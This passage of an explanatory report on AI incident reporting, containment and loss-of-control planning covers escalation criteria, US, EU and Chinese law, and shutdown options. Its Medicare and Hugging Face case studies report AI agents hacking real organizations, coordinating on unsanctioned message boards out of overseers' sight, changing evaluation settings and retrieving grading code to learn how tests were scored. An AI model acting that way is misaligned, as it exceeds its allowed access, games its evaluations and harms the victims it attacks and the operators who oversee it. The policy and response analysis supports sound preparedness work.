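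The official first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether existing rules exclude it, as they may exclude military uses. The official then checks for three events that call for immediate escalation even if nobody has confirmed any harm: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control. Gomez and colleagues borrowed this idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

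If none of those events has occurred, the official checks whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones. Related incidents count as one, so that many small harms can add up to a serious one. The official then rates the harm on a five-level scale, where Level 4 is severe and Level 5 is catastrophic, and asks whether several countries must work together to contain it. The last two criteria cover permanent damage in one country that affects others, and near misses that reveal a weakness other systems or countries may share.

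Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten incidents and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with an obvious AI role, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign, but less well for harm that builds up. At the peak of one incident, the AI model Grok produced about 6,700 sexualized or otherwise non-consensual fake images of people per hour. No single image was severe enough to escalate, so the case for escalation depended on grouping them. Even as a group, they reached only Level 3 in each category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions, and the scale had no way to add up harm across categories.

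This was a small test, and the same team wrote the criteria and judged the results, so it is better evidence of where the criteria are hard to apply than of how often they would give the right answer. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Discarding it may be correct for an international system, since one country's police can deal with a plot, but it would be a serious mistake for a national system.

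Some harms are ongoing and don't start with a distinct event. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule that waits for a distinct event would never respond to this kind of harm, and one that escalates whenever the harm exists would always be active. Gomez and colleagues recommend copying banks, which expect some fraud every year and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. Escalation would then depend on an abnormal change in the level of harm.

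This may be the closest thing to a trigger for the gradual loss of human influence, the catastrophe that fits a bow-tie diagram worst. But it works only if officials measure against a fixed baseline. If they compare each year with the one before and tolerate a rise of 10%, a harm that grows by 5% a year will double in about 14 years without ever reaching that threshold.

### Control incidents and near misses

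American agencies wrote a definition for incidents like the one at Hugging Face in October 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits set by their operator. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and may define an agent's task or keep the agent under human oversight. The document uses "super intelligence", the government's new term for advanced AI.

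"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. The hypothetical attack on a power grid is not a control incident, however much damage it does, because a group of people ordered it. Unauthorized bank transfers that an agent makes on its own would be a control incident, even if the agent never hacked anything.

A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. For example, an agent might find an open route to the internet and try to use it, but fail because an engineer happened to have unplugged the cable. Near misses are valuable because they reveal the same weaknesses as disasters, with much less harm. As Gomez and colleagues note, aviation authorities investigate them under a no-blame principle, since people who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet.

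Five months earlier, *AI Incident Management*, a presentation by officials at a NIST workshop (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm caused by the misuse or malfunction of AI. The October definition instead depends on what the agent did, so an agent that disables its own monitor counts even if nothing else happens. But an NSA press release (2026) describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". A company that relied on the press release could leave out incidents that stayed inside its own network, which are often the earliest warnings.

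The agencies have not settled how to measure severity. In their guidance, they tell organizations to set up clear indicators, criteria and severity scores, but they also list incident severity scores among the areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, one company's Level 2 could be as severe as another's Level 4, and an official who receives both reports can't tell which to read first.

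### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report some incidents. The table covers California's SB 53 as signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act with the changes that Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on when she signed it that December.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
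|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Critical safety incidents | Safety incidents, in terms close to California's | Serious incidents |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state, which is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Without undue delay, with limits of 2 to 15 days in the code of practice |
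| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

Under California's law, the 24-hour report goes to a police or public safety agency that can deal with the danger. The penalties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum is $1 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million, or 3%.

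Under California law, most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. A catastrophe also counts, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The exception, as Gomez and colleagues point out, is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but this counts only if the behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

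Gomez and colleagues make the same criticism of the EU's law, under which a serious incident generally means that harm has occurred. If thieves copy the weights of a dangerous model, the developer knows about the theft at once but may never learn what the thieves do with it. By the time harm is confirmed, a warning is too late to help. The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the law, partly fixes this. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

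In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. Those rules are separate from the duties of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models.

In December 2025, US President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes. Notifying the government is one of the ten practices in the October 2026 guidance, but all ten are voluntary.

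CIRCIA, a separate federal law passed in 2022, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks within 72 hours. It applies to victims, so it would cover a power company whose grid an AI agent had attacked. But the duty begins only once CISA issues a final rule, and *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in November that the rule was still awaiting White House review.

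### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had given it a harmless task, researching medical spending, and was running it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on The Guardian's reporting, adds some of the September dates.

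| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyberdefense agency | 88 |
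| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator know | 92 |
| September 22 | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, said that the agent had reached only aggregated medical statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He called the impact relatively minor but the delay in reporting utterly unacceptable.

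Under the October guidance, the breach looks like a clear control incident, since nobody had told the agent to hack anything. It is harder to place on IST's scale, because it happened during internal training and evaluation but hit a real government. The answer is also less obvious under the criteria from Gomez and colleagues, where it depends on whether OpenAI had "lost control" of an agent that it could presumably have switched off but wasn't watching. If it had, the breach calls for immediate escalation; otherwise it probably ends as an alert.

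OpenAI probably didn't have to report the breach to California, because it injured nobody and the published accounts don't describe the agent deceiving OpenAI to get around the company's controls. Even if OpenAI had reported it to California's emergency office, the Australian government would not have received the report unless that office passed it on.

Suppose, though, that OpenAI's deadline for reporting to Australia had run from August 12, by which time it had certainly found the breach. A 72-hour limit would have expired on August 15 and a 15-day limit on August 27. OpenAI's email came 26 days after the first date and 14 days after the second, so Australia could have learned of the breach weeks earlier under either limit. A deadline could not have shortened the 54 days before August 12, because OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs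 after the Hugging Face break-in.

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish investigating before sending the agencies a full report, and admitted it should have shared its early findings. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and promised to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. Public pressure seems to have contributed to some of its openness. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had not disclosed an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, until Reuters wrote about it.

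### Why a report is not a response

The Australian government also lost time after the warning arrived. OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened the email almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon, and began testing the claim on Monday. The email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but 12 days passed before Services Australia asked OpenAI for details.

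Those 12 days did little harm because the breach had ended in June, but they could have been disastrous if the agent had still been inside the portal or spreading to other agencies. Services Australia was also slow to report its own data breaches, with an audit finding that 117 of the 165 it reported to the privacy regulator over seven years took 50 days or more to report, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. That makes it hard to blame the novelty of AI for the slow handling of OpenAI's email.

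Incident reporting is difficult partly because governments collect reports for different reasons. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues for tying reporting rules to the public purposes they serve. If the purpose is to stop an attack, the report should reach somebody who can disconnect a server within hours, even if it is incomplete. If the purpose is to learn from many incidents, a complete report after several weeks is more useful. OpenAI waited for a complete account, although Australia needed an early report. The EU's code accommodates both purposes with a short first report and fuller ones later.

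California's choice of its emergency services office makes some sense, because the office coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes and so already knows how to reach other agencies at night. But SB 53 as signed sets no deadline for the office to act on the developers' reports it must review, and gives it no power to order a company to shut down a model. If a report arrived about an AI agent still attacking a power grid, the office would have to find an agency that could order a shutdown, or persuade the company to act.

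Responsibility is unclear elsewhere too. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as something still to clarify. Governments can settle some of this before an emergency by naming the official who receives a report, setting how many hours that official has to reply, and naming someone to take over if there is no answer. They can also test the arrangement by sending a fictional warning in the middle of the night and timing how long it takes someone to call back.

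## Containing an AI incident and recovering from it

Once a warning reaches someone who can act on it, responders have to confirm what is happening, preserve the evidence, stop the activity, warn those affected, restore services and decide when to resume. In an ordinary hack, the victim does most of this because nobody knows where the attacker is. An AI agent that acts without instructions usually runs on a known company's computers, and that company could switch it off in minutes if it knew what the agent was doing.

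NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their October 2026 guidance mainly for that company. The ten voluntary practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organization ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and secure the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyze evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
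| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

The agencies advise developers to give agents only the access that a task needs, and to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. They also advise developers to decide in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, and to build systems that can enforce those decisions automatically. Both people and AI systems should try to defeat the controls before anyone relies on them, but the agencies would use AI testers only where a tester that goes too far couldn't harm a critical system.

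### A response in order

Suppose an engineer at an AI company sees that one of its agents has logged in to a hospital's server during a test. The monitor might be faulty, a hacker might have taken over the agent, or the agent might be acting on its own. If it is a hacker, she needs to find out how the hacker got in. If the agent is acting on its own, she needs to check every other agent running the same model, since they may be doing the same thing. She may not find the cause quickly, so it helps to have a default response. OpenAI's rule, for example, is to pause the work unless staff can show within 30 minutes that a critical alarm is false.

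Stopping an agent can destroy the record of what it did, because switching off a computer erases its working memory. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, which makes it harder for one agent to leave anything behind for the next. Discarding the infrastructure after each task also destroys the evidence, so the developer has to store the logs somewhere the agents can't reach. A readiness checklist from the cybersecurity training organization SANS covers whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could only say that it had found no sign of tampering.

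Delaying containment also gives an attack more time. OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in four and a half days. At that rate, a responder who spends an hour copying files before stopping the attack allows about 160 more actions. She can often avoid choosing between copying files and stopping the attack by cutting the agents' network access first and leaving their computers running.

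The harm from interrupting an agent depends on what the agent is doing. A company can stop a test at once because no customers rely on it. Pausing an agent that schedules operations for 40 hospitals may disrupt little at 2 a.m. but cancel surgery at 9 a.m. Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, advises companies to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking their live services, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. He thinks the teams that respond well are the ones that "did the governance work when it was boring", and that they are no faster than other teams.

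After the agent is stopped, the hospital's server still needs to be cleaned up, and any passwords the agent copied still work. The hospital needs to know about the incident before the developer finishes investigating, so that it can change the passwords and save its own logs before the system overwrites them. Sometimes the victim notices first, so the agencies recommend that developers set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents.

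The agencies give the least attention to restoring services. Their one recovery practice covers when the developer may restart its agents, but not how the hospital gets its records back. For that, a victim has to turn to older plans, such as CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), which set out standard procedures for civilian federal agencies, from identifying an incident to recovering from it. Recovery is also harder when an agent has changed data than when it has only read it. If the hospital's last clean backup is five days old, staff must either re-enter five days of records or work out which ones the agent altered, which is another reason to preserve the logs.

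Deciding when to resume is difficult because agents that aren't running can't misbehave, so a pause without incidents proves very little. The evidence has to come from finding the cause and testing the new controls. According to Johnson, the agencies want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they have been informed of the risks. Executives have the authority to accept a costly delay, but they also have the strongest financial reasons to end it. The agencies recommend outside auditors, who could help with this conflict of interest. But critics have argued that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research organizations instead of established incident response firms.

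### Whom the guidance leaves out

The guidance is primarily for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. In its press release, NSA strongly encouraged every organization that uses the technology to adopt the practices, but a hospital that only uses an AI product has little use for advice on running a frontier training environment.

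Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. That is a little harsh, since a developer that followed all ten practices would work with the victims and accept their reports. But victims can't enforce a voluntary practice, and most had no relationship with the developer before its agent attacked them.

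SANS's checklist is closer to what a victim needs. SANS asks whether a company's plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers. It also asks what the company would do if its AI provider's model refused to examine the evidence during an incident. A model trained to refuse to handle attack code may refuse a defender trying to understand an attack, so a preventive measure can slow the response. SANS suggests having other computing capacity ready.

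The guidance also excludes attacks that people direct, because they aren't control incidents. On December 1, 2026, the FBI's director publicized a separate six-step program called Countershift, which Zurier describes as an effort to protect critical infrastructure and keep essential services running. But a power company under attack may not know whether a person is directing the agents, so it needs a plan that works either way.

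### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested most of these steps three months before the guidance came out. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which its agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

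| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents begin using unsanctioned message boards during training |
| July 7–13 | Period covered by nearly all the data in the independent investigation |
| July 19 | Five agents run commands on OpenAI's own research computers |
| By July 22 | OpenAI publicly acknowledges that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| August 26 | Wijk and colleagues publish their investigation |
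| October 16 | NIST, NSA and CISA release their guidance |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

OpenAI failed to detect the attack by its own agents in time to stop it. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI later explained at the Black Hat security conference that the agents had been using message boards for about two months before the attack. Hugging Face's security alarms went off, but OpenAI reportedly noticed only well after the attack was over.

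The incident continued after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Redwood Research notes that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued past July 13. In OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, the five agents on July 19 built on earlier work by other agents. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. So responders need to stop the agents now running and also look for what earlier agents left behind.

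Hugging Face's logs survived, and its investigators used them to reconstruct the agents' actions. OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. If they are right, storing the solutions more securely would not have removed the agents' main reason to break in.

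Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their agreement with the company covered only the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, not how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI could also redact the report, but the three wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they pointed out. The investigation is therefore good evidence about the agents but very limited evidence about the company.

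OpenAI paused training for two weeks and added new monitors. It also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28. The paper calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a full safety case, but acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

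California's lawsuit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI*. A court could establish what a developer owes the organizations its agents attack, which the voluntary guidance can't do. Johnson reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed that models had escaped from tests and hacked real organizations that summer. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones.

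### Plans for a loss of control

The Hugging Face incident was manageable because the agents depended on computers that OpenAI owned. Researchers have also planned for emergencies in which no single company can stop the AI. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers' safety frameworks contained no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also warned that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

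Governments have since acted on some of the recommendations from Somani and colleagues, who asked them to consider mandatory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 provides both. Somani and colleagues also asked for a shared definition of a loss of control. The October guidance defines a "control incident", a related but much broader term, and sets no common severity scale. So the United States still has no official threshold for declaring an AI emergency.

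*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a 2026 framework by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, covers only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A response plan cannot help when regaining control is impossible, so the only remedy is to make changes beforehand that keep it possible, even if costly. For example, engineers could fit power stations with physical shutdown controls that no software can override.

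For serious cases, Gruetzemacher distinguishes an accidental loss of control from an adversarial one, in which an AI system deliberately works against its operators. In an accident, for example, trading agents might react to one another too fast for people to intervene. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly. American stock exchanges have one that stops trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. It tripped four times in March 2020, and each time traders knew when the market would reopen.

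A quick reset is the wrong response to an adversary, which could simply wait for it. Against an adversarial system, Gruetzemacher recommends escalation, in which officials authorize increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He sorts both kinds of response into three classes:

| Class | Scale | Against an adversarial system | After an accidental loss of control |
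|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one facility | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, deploying another AI against it | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying computing power, coordinating with other countries | Emergency orders from regulators, dividing up national networks |
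| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and industry despite catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders |

The choice within each column depends on how deeply the AI is embedded in vital systems and how capable or fast it is. The most urgent adversarial case is a highly capable system that has just escaped and still depends on a few identifiable computers. Responders may have only a short time before targeted measures stop working. When a less capable system has spread widely, each copy is easy to stop but there are too many to find.

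The framework's main weakness is that responders may not know which column their incident belongs in. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of its scope, yet he wants extremely high confidence before anyone orders a Class 2 shutdown, and he concedes that reaching it may take time. The Hugging Face agents coordinated against their operator's controls, which looks adversarial, but even a team with six days and access to the agents' reasoning could say only that their motive seemed to be to learn how a test worked.

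The next step after containment is what Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralization, which means removing the AI before anyone lifts the restrictions, so that the emergency doesn't start again. An adversarial system might have left dormant copies or might try to persuade people to release it. He suggests restarting computers in a diagnostic "safe mode" after any loss of control. The surest method is to replace the affected networks and computers entirely, though he doubts that any society would accept the cost unless the damage had already been enormous.

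The restrictions themselves could kill people, since hospitals, water systems and food supplies all need electricity. This changes when officials should act. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, s the chance that a shutdown works, L the loss from the catastrophe and C the cost of the shutdown. On average, a shutdown is worth it if

p > C / (s × L)

If a shutdown does a tenth as much damage as the catastrophe and prevents it half the time, officials should act once the probability of catastrophe passes 20%. If stockpiles and backup generators halve the damage from a shutdown, they should act at 10%. Gruetzemacher makes the same argument without numbers, saying that a society that can survive a shutdown is more likely to order one in time. But it will also order more shutdowns over false alarms, which offsets part of the reduction in damage.

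### How far a shutdown reaches

What a shutdown can achieve depends mostly on where the model is running:

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| One company's data center | The company | Changes the agents made to other people's systems |
| Computers rented from many cloud companies | Each cloud company, once it knows which accounts to close | Copies on machines nobody has identified |
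| Private computers with downloaded open weights | Each owner | Every copy whose owner refuses or doesn't know about it |

A shutdown works well if someone orders it before the model's weights are copied outside the company. The company can cut the network, stop the agents and delete their working copies without anyone else's permission. Even then, stopping the agents may not stop the harm. The three reactors operating at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but they melted down because their fuel kept producing heat and the cooling failed. Similarly, faulty code that agents have already planted in a payment system can keep doing damage after the agents are stopped.

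An AI system is much harder to contain when it is being copied. If the number of copies doubles every day, responders must remove more than half of them daily to reduce the total. Suppose there are 1,000 copies at first. If responders remove 40% after each doubling, the number grows by 20% a day and reaches about 6,200 after ten days. If they remove 60%, it shrinks by 20% a day and falls to about 107 in the same period.

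Removing every copy of an AI is also difficult. If responders have an independent 99.9% chance of finding each of 1,000 copies, the chance that they find all of them is about 37% (0.999^1000). A single remaining copy may be enough to restart the incident. Large models need servers full of specialized chips, which limits where they can run and gives investigators something to look for. But small models now fit on consumer hardware, and they keep getting more capable.

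Responders usually can't shut down every copy of a model with open weights. If criminals use a downloaded model to attack a power grid, the police can seize the computers they find, but the developer can't disable the copies on other machines. Many copies will also be doing useful work for innocent users, including hospitals and security teams at other power companies. Responders then have to concentrate on stopping the attackers and protecting their targets.

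In 2025, RAND's Michael Vermeer assessed more drastic global options against a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher's paper lists them as shutting down the internet, using special-purpose AI, and detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude to disable electronics with the electromagnetic pulse.

Vermeer considers a complete global internet shutdown particularly difficult. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks in countries that may not agree to a shutdown. Gruetzemacher replies that partial disruption could still slow an AI system down, though the system would probably survive somewhere.

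The electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion would certainly damage electronics. In 1962 an American test about 250 miles above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 900 miles away. But a pulse strong enough to stop a rogue AI would also destroy much of the equipment people need to recover, and another nuclear power could mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

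Vermeer proposed two kinds of special-purpose AI for use against a rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" would find and remove the rogue, while "digital vermin" would spread quickly and compete with it for computing power, though Vermeer was unsure that they could compete. A hunter would probably need to be about as unconstrained as its target, so a government would be releasing a second dangerous system to catch the first. Both ideas are hypothetical, and Gruetzemacher would mainly use them after containment, because neither can quickly cut an AI system off from the power and networks it needs.

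### Who can give the order

Companies can switch off their own models, but governments' authority to make them do so is much less settled. In the United States, CISA (2025) published a draft update of the national plan for cyber incidents. The plan divides the work into four parts: helping to protect the affected systems, pursuing the attackers, providing intelligence, and the victim's own response. By established practice, CISA leads the protection work and the FBI leads the pursuit of attackers. The plan coordinates these agencies but gives none of them new power to shut down a private company's model.

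The US president arguably has clearer authority to close communications networks than to stop a single data center, even though closing a network is more drastic and would hurt millions of people. The Communications Act of 1934 allows a president to take control of or close communications networks during a war or the threat of one, but no statute is as specific about stopping a data center. Congress did not write the Act with AI in mind, and a court might have to decide whether it applied to an AI incident.

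The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for agencies to add AI to their existing incident response plans, as Raunak and Cihon showed at NIST's workshop in May 2026. In November, NIST still listed an update of its main incident response guidelines as future work. A 2026 bill in Congress would require a kill switch for AI. The law could ensure that developers build and maintain one, but someone would still need the authority to use it, a standard of evidence for doing so and a way to end the shutdown. The switch would also have no effect on copies outside the developer's control.

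The European Union has a more specific power under the AI Act, which lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. But the procedure comes from product regulation, where officials gather evidence and talk to the company before they act. These steps take time, so the procedure works better for withdrawing a model that is too dangerous to sell than for stopping an agent that will reach another hospital within the hour.

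China's leadership included AI in the national emergency plan it published in February 2025, alongside risks such as epidemics and cyberattacks. Chinese emergency management has four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In an AI incident, the government would therefore already have a chain of command for directing companies and local officials. American guidance instead starts with the developer, and following it is voluntary.

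The Chinese plan is general, however, and subordinate plans cover particular emergencies, such as earthquakes and nuclear accidents, in more detail. Officials facing an AI emergency would need the same kind of detail, including who can order a cloud company to close an account. China also has several of the leading developers of open-weight models, and Beijing could not withdraw copies that people abroad have already downloaded.

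Some people in Australia have proposed a national AI crisis plan. The slow handling of the Medicare breach suggests that the plan could start by naming an official to contact the developer on the first day. It could also specify who takes over if several agencies are under attack at once. The plan couldn't force an American company to answer, so Australia would also need an arrangement with the United States or the company.

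Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, has argued for drafting international agreements before an AI crisis. Nuclear safety offers a precedent. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments needed only until September to adopt two treaties, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping them respond, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already written voluntary guidelines on both subjects. An equivalent for AI might set out whom to notify about stolen model weights, how to ask a foreign cloud company to stop running a copy, and what evidence to share. Governments would find it harder to agree in advance on a shutdown that crosses borders, because the country asking for it may not be the one that loses power or internet access.

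## What preparedness leaves out

Hardly anyone has used a plan for containing an AI incident, so the best evidence on whether such planning works comes from COVID-19, which hit countries that had spent years preparing for a pandemic. That evidence is mixed, and critics of preparedness also raise objections that a better plan would not resolve.

### High scores and high death rates

In October 2019, two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first COVID-19 cases, NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security launched the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries on how ready they are for an epidemic. Researchers used public sources to answer the 140 questions behind the scores, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index finds no country prepared epidemics or pandemics* (2019)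 reports an average score of 40.2 out of 100. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second, but both soon had some of the highest reported COVID-19 death rates among rich countries.

They fit a wider pattern. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the larger EU countries and the UK, better-prepared countries had more deaths per person early in the pandemic. The correlation was 0.52, on a scale from −1 to 1. It had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that better-prepared countries had fewer deaths per person.

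Some of the early pattern came from differences in how countries count deaths and how old their people are. Suppose a rich country with many old people records all of its 3,000 deaths per million, which is about normal for its age structure. A poor, young country records 400 but misses four out of five deaths, so it really has 2,000. If only 800 would be expected for its age structure, it has done much worse than the rich country. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) found that better-prepared countries also keep more complete records, so preparation makes this problem worse.

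In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in *The Lancet*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) corrected for both age and missing deaths. They estimated infections, and deaths per infection, in 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for factors governments can't easily change, such as age, income and altitude, they compared the results with 12 preparedness measures. None of these measures had a meaningful association with either outcome, but trust did. If the link is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have cut infections worldwide by about 40%, and doing the same for trust in government, by about 13%.

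That condition is far from certain, because low trust tends to go with inequality and corruption, and the study left most of the variation in infections unexplained. But *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (2024) found a similar pattern within one country, with lower mortality where people trusted one another more.

A year after the *Lancet* study, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a different conclusion about the index. For 183 countries, they divided excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) in 2020 and 2021 by the deaths each country would have had if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. The world average for this ratio was 1.79. After an adjustment for income, the ratio was 0.21 lower for each extra 5 points on the index.

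Both studies adjusted for age and uncounted deaths, and both used estimates from the same research institute, so those factors can't explain why they disagree. But the studies measured different outcomes, and Bollyky and colleagues controlled for more background factors. The later result is also fragile, since it disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues switched to excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Some of that team had helped create the index, although the team reported the failed check itself.

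Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, suggest that the scores may partly reflect national wealth. Across 59 countries, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Once they separated rich economies from emerging ones, the link weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. Rich countries had both higher scores and fewer deaths, which is enough to produce a correlation even if what the index measures does not reduce deaths. In the study by Ledesma and colleagues, the strongest predictor was the part of the index that covers areas such as effective government. Countries that scored well for rehearsing their plans did not have significantly fewer deaths, though the margin of error is wide enough that rehearsal could still have a real benefit.

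The best reply is that the index measures what a country has, and the United States failed to use much of what it had. NTI's *Risky Business* adds that a top score never meant the country was ready, since no country was. That seems fair, but it means the score can't be used to predict which countries will use what they have. An AI company's written incident plan is similarly no guide to whether the company will follow it.

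### Planning for deaths

As COVID-19 arrived, England's deputy chief medical officer called the UK an "international exemplar" in preparedness, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, found that the UK's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was about influenza. Planners assumed that half the population might fall ill and that 2.5% of the sick might die, which means up to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million.

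The strategy aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in three weeks. At the upper end, that is 7,500 extra deaths a day during those three weeks, compared with roughly 1,700 deaths in the country on an ordinary day. Hallett found that, under the strategy, being well prepared meant being able to manage that many deaths, and that its planners had not adequately considered how to prevent them.

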